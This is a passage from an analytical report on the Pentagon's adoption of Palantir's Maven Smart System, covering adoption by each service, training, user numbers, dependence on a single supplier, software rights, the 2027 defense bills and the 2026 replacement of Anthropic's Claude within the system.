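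For a headquarters that has just received MSS, the software and the computers that run it are materiel. Doctrine would set out what the staff must check before they act on an AI detection, and training would cover how to do so. Organization includes the commander's decision about which section manages the system. Leadership covers the education of commanders who may never operate MSS but have to judge what their staff show them. Facilities include secure rooms and data centers, and policy covers questions such as which information the staff may share with allies.

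Personnel could be the hardest item for MSS, because the software may change how many people a headquarters needs. CSIS quotes an assessment that about 20 people using MSS in the 18th Airborne Corps' 2023 and 2024 exercises matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. If that held in combat, a corps would need far fewer people to find targets but more who could manage data and build applications. Besides buying licenses, a service would have to change its career paths and staffing tables, which takes years.

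Emelia Probasco told DefenseScoop that program-of-record status mattered mainly as a signal to the services "to take care of all the training and maintenance", which she thinks they put off until a system becomes a program of record. In her view, MSS had no formal training and a "compute gap", or shortage of computing capacity, "just because it wasn't a program of record". A budget officer has reason to wait, because money for instructors competes with money for fuel and ammunition, and a prototype may disappear the year after the officer spends money on it.

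The dates support only part of her argument about training. The Marine Corps bought its first service license in August 2025 and told units how to get training the next month, half a year before the memo. The Army spent a week teaching its own trainers in late February 2026. Both services evidently started because their units were already using MSS. However, the Marine message called MSS a "Joint Program of Record", so the Marines may have acted partly because they thought it already had that status. The Army also planned to wait for a formal designation before combining its separate training efforts into one plan, which is the kind of delay Probasco described.

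Her explanation of the computing shortage is less convincing, because the new status can't supply much of what is missing. James Mazol, Michael's deputy, called computing power one of the department's biggest challenges in September 2026, six months after the memo. According to Harper, he said that the department can't train an AI model on classified data in an ordinary commercial data center, and that secure computing is very expensive. Demand is also rising faster than the number of users. In May, Stanley told Congress that the number of users had quadrupled and the amount of data the AI consumed each day had grown eightfold.

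The Pentagon has responded with a plan called AI Arsenal, which would serve military AI in general. Stanley described national data centers of at least 100 megawatts for training the largest models, regional centers of at least 10 megawatts for the commands, and portable units that troops could carry on trucks or ships. He noted that Iran had attacked commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war. Such attacks are an obvious risk for a command that rents computing power near the fighting. Funding for AI Arsenal was still before Congress in September. Program-of-record status could help MSS get a share of the new capacity if that capacity is built.

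### The Marine Corps

The Marine Corps appears to have described its adoption of MSS in more detail than any other service. Adoption began in September 2024, when I Marine Expeditionary Force, one of the Corps' three main combat formations, submitted an urgent request for AI-enabled software to manage battles. Headquarters approved a service-wide solution in March 2025. Meanwhile, a limited number of users in all three expeditionary forces tried out MSS in an extended evaluation.

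The U.S. Marine Corps signed its contract with Palantir on 15 August 2025. It announced that the contract gave access to "all Marines", but it told units that the license covered only listed commands and worked only on SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for information classified up to secret. Those commands included the three expeditionary forces, special operations forces, most of the headquarters staff and the commands for training and logistics. Anyone in them with a SIPRNet account could also have an MSS account. The Corps left the reserves for later, although a reservist who joined a unit already using MSS could get access through that unit.

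The message also warned of "heavy demand for training support". Project Dynamis, the Marine team in charge of the rollout, would decide which units received trainers first and publish an implementation plan. In the meantime, the message referred units to lessons that other Marines and the Army had recorded, and to an online discussion group. This approach was reasonable for a service learning a new system, but it left individual commands to work out most of the details.

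Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reported that about 5,500 Marines had used MSS in the month before a Marine conference on it in late August 2026. That was roughly 3% of the Corps's approximately 170,000 active-duty members, after a year with an unlimited license. The low percentage suggests that the number of licenses was not what limited use. It doesn't mean that the license was wasted, because many Marines have no SIPRNet account and no reason to plan a strike.

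Some of those 5,500 may have been filing reports. From 7 July, all Marine units had to report their operations, activities and investments through an application inside MSS called the Operational Data Integration Nexus, or ODIN, according to Military Times' *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (2026). ODIN replaced a manual process for situation reports and reviews after an operation. The Marine Corps made MSS compulsory for this one routine task, though no published part of the memo requires it to do so. A few people can file the reports for a whole unit, which may explain why every unit was using MSS but most Marines were not.

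The licensing agreement of 1 October 2026 opened MSS to all Marine commands, including Marine Forces Reserve, on every network their members have permission to use. A person familiar with the work told Vincent that this meant "unfettered access" to the unclassified, secret and top secret versions. The unclassified version could add the most users, since it is open to Marines who never work on a secret network. The change also fits the expectation in the memo, reported by ArcaMax, of wider access at regional headquarters and on networks.

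The Corps told its commands to name an MSS implementation lead, who must find their counterparts in the headquarters above and the units below. Commands headed by generals also report their lead's name to Project Dynamis and Task Force Maven, another Marine team working on the system. An "updated" implementation plan is to follow separately, so an earlier version presumably exists. The largest Marine headquarters still get their accounts through the combatant commands they serve, so the Corps' own license doesn't cover all its users.

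Commands also have less reason to buy a rival product. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Software Information Resource Manual* lists MSS among the shared tools that units can use instead of buying "individualized or redundant solutions". The list also includes the department's War Data Platform and a mapping tool called the Tactical Assault Kit.

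### The Army

The Army manages the contract through which everyone is supposed to buy MSS, but it doesn't appear to have published an order for all its units to adopt the system, or a count of its licenses or users. The Army's most visible work has been on training.

That work started before the memo. From 23 to 27 February 2026, the Army trained a group of its own instructors on Maven at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*). Mike Clowser, who led the training plan, said units were receiving Maven "so fast" that the Army had to teach it as quickly as possible. Leaders at the Command and General Staff College planned to add it to the core course for mid-career officers, and two other Army schools also planned to teach it.

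By June the Army had a standard set of courses. The Mission Command Center of Excellence's *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026) lists a two-hour overview for senior leaders, a six-hour course for operators and a 40-hour course for "builders", who assemble applications from ready-made parts with little or no programming. The Army was also developing a ten-day course for people who would automate how data is moved and build more advanced tools. The operator course came with 70 tutorial videos and an AI chatbot that answers questions about procedure.

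Six hours is probably enough to learn to use the map and turn data layers on and off, but it's much less clear whether that is enough to learn when to distrust what the map shows. The published course descriptions focus on mapping and building applications. They don't mention practice in spotting wrong or outdated information, although the courses may cover it.

The same account describes the training of one reserve unit, the 166th Regional Support Group in Puerto Rico. In early June, a team visited the unit to help it move to MSS from the Command Post Computing Environment, the Army's older command-post software, which needs its own stacks of servers and displays fixed positions for friendly and enemy forces. Twelve soldiers took the operator and builder courses. The instructors then helped them build a display from simulated data for coming drills, and copied the MSS displays of the unit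 that the 166th was going to replace. The Army said this put the 166th months ahead of schedule.

Colonel Laura Miller, the group's commander, said that it "lacked immediate access to MSS", which was why it needed to train quickly before deploying. Someone else has to provide the cloud, the network and the data, so the Army's statement that MSS "requires only a user license" is true only of what the unit itself has to bring. The group also had to assign an information systems officer to look after its displays, a small example of the personnel work on the checklist.

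The Mission Command Center of Excellence closed twenty days after publishing this account, as part of a wider Army reorganization. Its people and duties moved mainly to a new Transformation Integration Directorate, according to *Combined Arms Command to inactivate Mission Command Center of Excellence* (Stenson, 2026). The training seems to have continued after the move. In August, the directorate's head, Paul Reese, said that the Army was putting MSS into the staff college and "rapidly trying to build classes" for soldiers before they received it (AFCEA, *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization*, 2026). He also expected every unit to receive part of one of the Army's own new command systems within about 30 months, so many soldiers may have to learn one of those systems as well as MSS.

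The National Guard is adopting MSS too. Soldiers at the National Guard Bureau, which coordinates the state Guard forces, were already taking a class on it in February 2026. In September, Mazol named the bureau as one of the places where the department was expanding access.

### The Navy, Air Force and Space Force

The clearest Navy statement about MSS dates from August 2025, when Vice Admiral Karl Thomas said it had more than 17,000 users. According to Station HYPO's *4 information warfare updates from Navy Vice Adm. Karl Thomas* (2025), that figure covered all the combatant commands as well as the fleets, so it doesn't show how many sailors used MSS. Thomas said people had found it useful in every area of naval warfare. The Navy was also investing in technology and training for its maritime operations centers, the headquarters from which commanders direct fleets.

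No Navy-wide license or order to adopt MSS appears to be public. The Navy could order licenses through the Army Research Laboratory's 2024 contract, and its fleets can get accounts through the commands they support, as large Marine headquarters do. The Navy may therefore make considerable use of MSS even without its own contract.

The Air Force and Space Force could use the same contract, and CSIS says that MSS features still in development in 2024 are now in "widespread use across every military service". This is good evidence that both services use MSS, but CSIS doesn't give user numbers for either or describe their training or any service-wide order. Space Command's adoption of MSS is weak evidence about the Space Force, because the command draws on people from every service.

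### The Coast Guard

The Coast Guard is a military service but belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, so Feinberg's memo doesn't apply to it, though it is pursuing MSS anyway. Harper (2026) reported in *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* that the service included the software in a modernization plan released in November.

The Coast Guard wants MSS for much the same reasons as the Pentagon. The plan says the Coast Guard must "drastically compress decision cycles and increase their accuracy", and it would use MSS with other tools to combine sensor data, intelligence and reports from crews. The service is also developing Coastal Sentinel, a project to link its existing sensors, with work due to begin in San Diego in fiscal 2027. A Coast Guard officer looking for a smuggler's boat and a Navy officer tracking a warship both have too many separate feeds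 to watch. The Coast Guard also works alongside the Navy abroad, which makes a shared picture useful, although Harper doesn't list this among the plan's reasons.

The Coast Guard is outside the memo's chain of command, which makes buying MSS less straightforward. The Army Enterprise Agreement is open to Defense Department agencies, and the Coast Guard isn't one, so it may need a separate contract or an arrangement for the Pentagon to order on its behalf. It would also need its own money. Congress gave it $24.6 billion in the July 2025 tax and spending law, and it has already committed nearly $20 billion of that. Its leaders want $20 billion a year for new equipment and the cost of operating that equipment. Harper's account of the plan doesn't include a price, number of licenses or start date for MSS.

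### How many people use MSS

Officials have given several totals without saying what they count as a user. The totals could include people who were entitled to an account but never opened one, or who opened one for an exercise and never logged in again. Only the Marines' figure of 5,500 clearly measures use within a particular month.

CSIS cites a report of more than 20,000 users across the department in May 2025, which is higher than the 17,000 Thomas gave three months later. The two figures probably measure different things. Mazol said there were about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September. If these totals are roughly comparable, the number of users doubled about every seven months between May 2025 and September 2026, close to Palantir's claim that it doubled every six.

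The figures from the spring of 2026 are harder to reconcile. Stanley told Congress in May that MSS had "over 50 thousand users", while CSIS estimated about 80,000 by assuming the earlier growth had continued. If Stanley's fourfold increase began with the war, it doesn't fit Mazol's figures either, because four times the January total would be 200,000. He may have measured from an earlier date, or counted only people supporting the campaign. He also said that hundreds of people could work with shared material at the same time, a more modest measure of activity than the number of accounts.

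In the same testimony, Stanley said that the question for AI-enabled warfare in general was how to reach "over three million users", roughly the department's entire military and civilian workforce. By the September count, MSS had reached about 3% of them. Mechanics and payroll clerks, for example, seem unlikely to all need a targeting system, and the department already has a separate portal for general AI tools, GenAI.mil, which had 1.2 million users in May. The aim makes more sense for MSS if it also becomes a place to manage supplies, staffing and budgets.

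### Systems replaced and new uses

That is the direction Stanley described at a conference in September 2026. Defense One's account doesn't name the "six, eight, ten" systems he said MSS had already replaced, and they may overlap with the eight or nine that targeting staff once had to consult. Elsewhere, MSS is known to have replaced European Command's older operations display, the Army's command-post software in some units and the Marines' manual reports. These replacements save money only when an organization shuts down the old system, since a headquarters that keeps both has to maintain and train people on both.

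The war with Iran pushed the department toward new uses for MSS. Stanley said the war had shown the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. A commander who can approve targets faster also uses up missiles faster, and may not know how soon more will arrive. CDAO therefore wants to add simulations and data on force readiness and location, supply chains and budgets to MSS, so that planners can check whether they can sustain the operations they want to carry out.

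At a second conference later that month, Stanley said the department was "really good" at tactical uses but not at connecting its supply and logistics data, which it would need to plan for a war lasting 90, 120 or 180 days. A CDAO team started on part of this work during the Iran campaign by setting up two-way sharing of some logistics and personnel data on the War Data Platform. But Stanley wants to trace supplies from before they are "even in the government's hands", which would mean maintaining connections to suppliers' records as well as the military's own.

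## Dependence on one supplier and the pace of change

The more work MSS takes over, the more it matters how quickly its developers can improve it and whether the Pentagon could manage without Palantir. Program-of-record status could affect both, because it brings steadier money but also more rules, and it gives every service a reason to build its routines around one company's product.

### Speed and structure

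Emelia Probasco of CSET thinks Maven became "unbelievably successful because it has very little structure". She told DefenseScoop that it would not have grown as it did had it become a program of record earlier, and she wondered whether the new status would "squash the innovation" that made it popular. She thought the status "wasn't necessary", despite its value as a signal to the services.

A formal program could slow changes to the software. An engineer who sits with a targeting team can notice a problem on Monday and release a fix by Friday. In a traditional program, someone first has to check whether the fix matches the approved requirements, which budget can pay for it, and whether it needs new tests. Each check has a purpose, but officers may stop requesting changes if they expect each one to take months. If superiors judge the program on cost and schedule, its manager also has a reason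 to avoid changes that put either at risk.

Stanley made a similar criticism of programs of record in the same May testimony to Congress in which he announced that MSS was becoming one. He said that when Project Maven began, the department's programs of record too often delivered technology that was "obsolete upon arrival" or solved the wrong problems. Such programs, he said, "are built for scale – but they are not built for speed".

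The two positions are compatible if MSS now mainly needs to grow and the department experiments elsewhere. Stanley's answer was the "Pacesetting Project", a small, fast effort modeled on the early Project Maven. CDAO had started seven of these projects by May, including Ender's Foundry, a simulation environment for developing new tactics. The MSS program can then concentrate on reliable service while other teams take the risks. The weak point is the handover, because Pentagon prototypes have often stalled when they were ready for wider use but no established program had the money or desire to adopt them.

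The best argument for the new status is that informal arrangements cause delays too. A team that borrows money from several offices has to keep asking for it, and can't easily reserve computing power or hire instructors for future years. Feinberg's case for stable funding is therefore partly about speed. MSS has also outgrown the conditions in which it developed, since a command at war can't put up with a broken data feed the way one corps on an exercise can.

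The rules for software are also less rigid than they were. If MSS uses the software acquisition pathway, it must release updates at least once a year. A yearly release is slow for AI, since language models go out of date within months, but the program could release updates every week.

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) project, which is replacing the service's battlefield network, offers some evidence of how these rules work in practice. It consists of several acquisition programs, and most of its software follows the pathway. According to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), planning began in September 2024, and within a year the Army had hired two companies to build prototypes and started monthly tests with one division. Since May 2024, the Army has twice revised its description of what it needs, partly because of what it learned in tests.

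The Army doesn't expect to equip all 11 divisions and four corps on its list with NGC2 until the end of fiscal 2032. GAO found no detailed schedule and no estimate of the full cost. Much of the wait is for hardware, since radios and other communications equipment account for more than half of the money requested for 2026. NGC2 has shown only that a formal effort can build and test prototypes quickly, whereas MSS reached most of its users without formal status.

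Probasco's explanation is plausible but hard to test, because Maven is a single case. Many loosely managed prototypes disappear without outsiders hearing about them, and MSS also benefited from keen commanders and, more recently, a war. Feinberg's order hasn't visibly slowed the growth in users, but user numbers don't measure how fast the software improves. The time between a user's request and a working update, compared before and after the transition, would be a better measure, but the Pentagon hasn't published it.

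### The precedent of DCGS-A

Palantir's history with the Army includes a notorious example of a slow formal program, the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A). This program of record brought together intelligence reports, imagery and intercepted communications for analysts, a job that overlaps with that of MSS. The Army had contractors assemble and develop the system to its specifications. Soldiers in Afghanistan complained that it was unreliable and hard to use, and some units asked for Palantir's software instead.

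In December 2015 the Army invited bids for a second version, again seeking a contractor to develop it. Palantir had a finished product to sell and could not offer it on those terms. It protested to GAO, which rules on contract disputes as well as auditing programs. After losing, it sued in the US Court of Federal Claims.

On 31 October 2016, Judge Marian Blank Horn ruled for Palantir. A 1994 law requires agencies to find out whether commercial products can meet their needs before they pay for new development, and the Army had not properly done so. She barred the Army from awarding the contract until it complied. A federal appeals court upheld her decision in 2018.

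After the ruling, the Army still had to hold a competition. The court had not found that Palantir's product was better or ordered the Army to buy it. In March 2018 the Army chose Palantir and Raytheon, a large defense contractor, to compete for work worth up to $876 million over ten years. Soldiers tried both products, and a year later the Army picked Palantir's.

DCGS-A supports the worry that a program of record can commit a service to a poor approach for years, because the program's requirements, staff and contractors all assume that approach. But the main mistake was the Army's decision to develop its own software, which program-of-record status did not require. Palantir's product later became part of the same program. MSS, by contrast, starts with a commercial product that people already use.

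If another company has a better product in 2030, officials whose program assumes MSS could ignore it, much as the Army once ignored Palantir. That company might also have a weaker case in court than Palantir did. The 1994 law favors commercial products over custom development, but it doesn't help one commercial product against another. The company would have to rely on the ordinary competition rules, and the Army has already bought from Palantir without competition on the grounds that no other company could supply the product.

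### How dependence develops

The Army's dependence on Palantir comes mostly from the work of replacing what the company has supplied. Its contract adds little to that dependence, because the Army can stop ordering without a penalty.

Much of the work of switching to another supplier would involve the data. Every radar, database or intelligence feed has its own format, and Palantir's software converts their data into common objects, such as a ship, a building or a military unit, with links between them and rules about who may see what. The Pentagon could copy the original records to another company's system, but engineers would then have to rebuild the objects, links and permissions for each source.

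Users add to the dependence as they adapt the software to their own jobs. A headquarters decides which columns its targeting screen needs and who approves each step, and the Army teaches some soldiers to build their own applications. Only some of those skills would carry over to other software. Broad licenses also discourage competitors. Once a service has paid for all its units to use MSS, a rival has to persuade a commander to pay for another product when the unit can use MSS for free.

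None of this requires bad faith by Palantir, and the arguments for accepting dependence on one supplier are serious. MSS is useful largely because everyone can look at the same picture. If the Army and the Navy bought incompatible systems, their staffs might have to return to copying targets by hand. A single supplier is also easier to hold responsible when something fails, and Palantir can spread development costs over its other customers.

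A former senior defense official who supported much of Feinberg's plan worried about how far Palantir might take it. If the company tried to make MSS "the platform of platforms" for command and control, the official told DefenseScoop, "that would lock them in for a decade." The official didn't explain the figure, but it is plausible for a system that every command would have to replace while continuing to operate. In the meantime, Palantir would have less reason to offer good prices, because its customer could not leave quickly.

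### Who owns Maven Smart System

Some reports describe MSS as government property, but Stanley has described it as Palantir's software-as-a-service product, meaning the customer pays for access to software that the supplier owns and maintains. The purchasing records support Stanley's description, since they show that the Pentagon buys licenses, which it would not need for software it owned.

The confusion probably has two causes. People often use "Maven" for both NGA's program, which does belong to the government, and Palantir's Maven Smart System. Palantir also operates a government-owned data environment for CDAO, which people could easily mistake for the whole system.

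The Pentagon hasn't published the license terms, so the table below combines the known facts with the usual defense rules.

| Part of MSS | Probable owner | What the Pentagon could take to another supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir's platform | Palantir | Nothing, since the right to use it depends on the license |
| Military data | The US government, except for data it gets from companies and allies | The records, but perhaps not Palantir's way of organizing them |
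| Image-recognition models | Depends on each contract; the government probably has broad rights to models it paid companies to develop | The models it has rights to, once engineers connect them to the new system |
| Language models | The AI companies | Nothing, though it could license the same models for use elsewhere |
| Applications | Whoever wrote them, unless a contract provides otherwise | The design and perhaps the code, although applications that rely on Palantir's tools would need rewriting |

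Under those rules, the department normally gets the same license to commercial software as any other customer, unless it negotiates for more. For noncommercial software, its rights depend on who paid for development. If the government paid for everything, it can use and share the code freely. If the government and the company shared the cost, the government usually gets "government purpose rights", which allow it to give the code to another contractor for government work but not for commercial sale. If the company paid for everything, the government's rights are much narrower.

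Custom work that CDAO pays Palantir's engineers to do, such as connecting a new sensor, could give the Pentagon broader rights than it has to the platform itself. Those rights would help a new supplier only if the Pentagon had kept the code and could show who paid for it. Even then, a connection designed for Palantir's platform might be of little use without it.

### Other suppliers

Besides paying other companies to build applications on MSS, the Pentagon wants to maintain a pipeline for developing and releasing them, according to budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop. This could reduce the department's dependence on Palantir for particular tools. For example, it could replace a logistics application it disliked and leave the rest alone. But each application that works only on MSS also gives the department another reason to keep the platform, because switching would mean losing that application.

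In May 2024, CDAO announced a more ambitious initiative called Open DAGIR (Open Data and Applications Government-owned Interoperable Repositories) to separate data from the platforms and applications that use it. The government would keep control of its data, companies would keep their intellectual property, and the department could replace one supplier without replacing them all. The approach is sensible, but CDAO chose Palantir to operate the first data environment, so other companies would need to connect to the one with the most to lose from competition. Moving a command's data and working applications from Palantir's platform to another company's would be a convincing test, but there doesn't seem to be a public example of that.

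NGC2 is better evidence that the military can buy command software from other companies. The Army gave separate prototype agreements to Anduril, a defense technology company, and Lockheed Martin. The 4th Infantry Division is testing Anduril's version and the 25th is testing Lockheed's. Officials told GAO that using several vendors encourages innovation and lets the Army change its mind. The Army can add companies later because its invitation for proposals stays open for two years.

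The Army also wants every unit to have the same data capabilities, whichever company's software it uses. If that works, it will weaken the argument that a shared picture needs a single product. For fiscal 2026, the Army requested about $355 million for NGC2's data and applications, more than the roughly $240 million the Pentagon planned to spend on the program that pays for MSS.

But NGC2 would not replace MSS, because it is for divisions and corps in the field, while MSS mainly connects the combatant commands and other large headquarters. Palantir is also involved in NGC2, since Anduril named it as a team member when announcing its award in 2025. Lockheed's prototype is therefore the clearer alternative. The Army has shown that it can maintain competition when it starts a new system, which is much easier than introducing competition to a system that 100,000 people already use.

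### The 2027 defense bills

Congress is considering giving the Pentagon more rights over what it buys. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, compared the House and Senate versions of the annual defense policy bill as they stood in July. Both versions would make government purpose rights the default, so a contractor that wanted tighter control of its work would have to justify an exception. The main aim is to let the military repair its own equipment, but a right to share code with another contractor could also help the Pentagon change software suppliers.

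The House version is much broader. It would cover all technical data and computer software under a contract, subcontract or other agreement unless the company showed that the provision should not apply. As written, that includes commercial software like MSS. Palantir could probably argue that it developed its core platform with its own money, but that argument would be harder to make for work the Pentagon paid for.

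The Senate version, as quoted by Defense Daily, applies to software delivered under contracts "for the acquisition of noncommercial products". The Pentagon buys MSS as a commercial product, so the provision would almost certainly not cover the platform. Custom engineering might still qualify. The word "delivered" could also matter, because a company that sells access to software may never hand over its source code.

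Even the House version might not change much for MSS. New contracting rules often don't apply to existing agreements, and the Army signed its ten-year agreement with Palantir in 2025. The provision could also still be dropped in negotiations between the House and Senate, as a similar proposal was the year before.

Some other provisions in Field's comparison would matter more directly. One would stop companies from using government data to train commercial AI models, which would protect the data, the part of MSS that the Pentagon most clearly owns. The House bill encourages modular designs with documented connections between parts, and would create digital libraries to store those designs. But it would also apply fewer contract clauses to commercial products, which makes buying easier and could leave the government with less control. The comparison lists a requirement for second suppliers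 of some rocket motors, but none for command software.

### Replacing Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon had to replace an important component of MSS, Anthropic's language model Claude, after a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic would not let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon said it had to be free to use technology "for all lawful purposes", and that a supplier should not "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting a critical capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions, according to Fortune (2026).

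On 27 February, the day before the Iran campaign began, Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label lets the government exclude a company whose products it considers vulnerable to threats such as spying or sabotage. The department formally notified Anthropic on 4 March, canceled its contracts and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

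The Pentagon could not stop using Claude immediately, however, and President Trump allowed six months for the change. In court, Anthropic pointed out that it was contradictory to call its product a security risk while requiring the company to keep supplying it. The Pentagon could reasonably answer that suddenly removing a tool in the middle of a war would also be dangerous, but it would then be conceding how much commanders had come to rely on Claude.

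Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, the same day that Feinberg signed his memo, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The courts have disagreed:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Ruled for Anthropic at an early stage |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend the other designation during the case |
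| August | Federal district court in California | Found the designation before it unlawful |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Upheld the other designation by 2 votes to 1 |

In August the California court called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But a month later, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the appeals court's majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security work. This ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude and bar it from defense work, despite the California decision (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press).

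On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks they probably will, since the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. A victory would lift the ban but would not require the Pentagon to buy Claude again.

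Replacing Anthropic's tools took more than seven months. In mid-March, Stanley said it would take over a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in the Iran campaign, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools and moved the work in Maven to other models. 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), a Korean account of the BBC's findings, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

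Scientific American explained why replacing Claude is slow. Engineers have to remove each connection separately, and the new model needs security approval before it can run on a classified network. Users also have to adjust because every model makes different kinds of mistakes, so an officer who has learned when to distrust Claude may not know when to distrust its replacement.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He has an obvious interest in presenting MSS as adaptable, and the Pentagon hasn't published a comparison of the models' performance. But the basic claim that MSS can run without Claude is well supported. In March the director of the Marine Corps' Project Dynamis said the Marines would use MSS without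 Claude (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

The Pentagon can therefore replace a supplier when its leaders insist, even during a war. Claude was relatively easy to replace, though, because it was one component on a platform that stayed in place, and several companies sold similar models. Replacing Palantir would mean changing the platform itself, including the data connections and the screens that people use all day. If seven months is a fair guide to replacing a language model, replacing MSS would surely take years. Palantir came out of the dispute in a strong position. It kept its place in MSS when the model changed, and it still works with Anthropic, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*.

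### Palantir's political ties

Anthropic's experience shows that a supplier's relations with the administration can matter as much as its product. Palantir's relations are much better. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight told DefenseScoop that people should examine how close "these tech barons" are to President Trump's administration. She said Peter Thiel, Palantir's chairman, was "incredibly close to the vice president". JD Vance once worked for Thiel's investment firm, and Thiel helped fund his 2022 Senate campaign.

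Palantir did not answer the point directly. A spokesperson said the company "is proud to support our armed forces" and referred questions about Maven to the Pentagon.

Burger did not say that Thiel or anyone else had influenced Feinberg's decision, and no public evidence shows that they did. The history of MSS also suggests other reasons for its success. The Army awarded the main contract in May 2024, under President Biden, after years of exercises in which officers came to like the software. Political ties could still affect later decisions, such as how hard the Pentagon bargains over prices or whether it gives a competitor a fair chance. Outsiders could more easily dismiss the concern if the Army had held a competition, or if the Pentagon published Michael's recommendation on MSS and its reasons for relying on Palantir.
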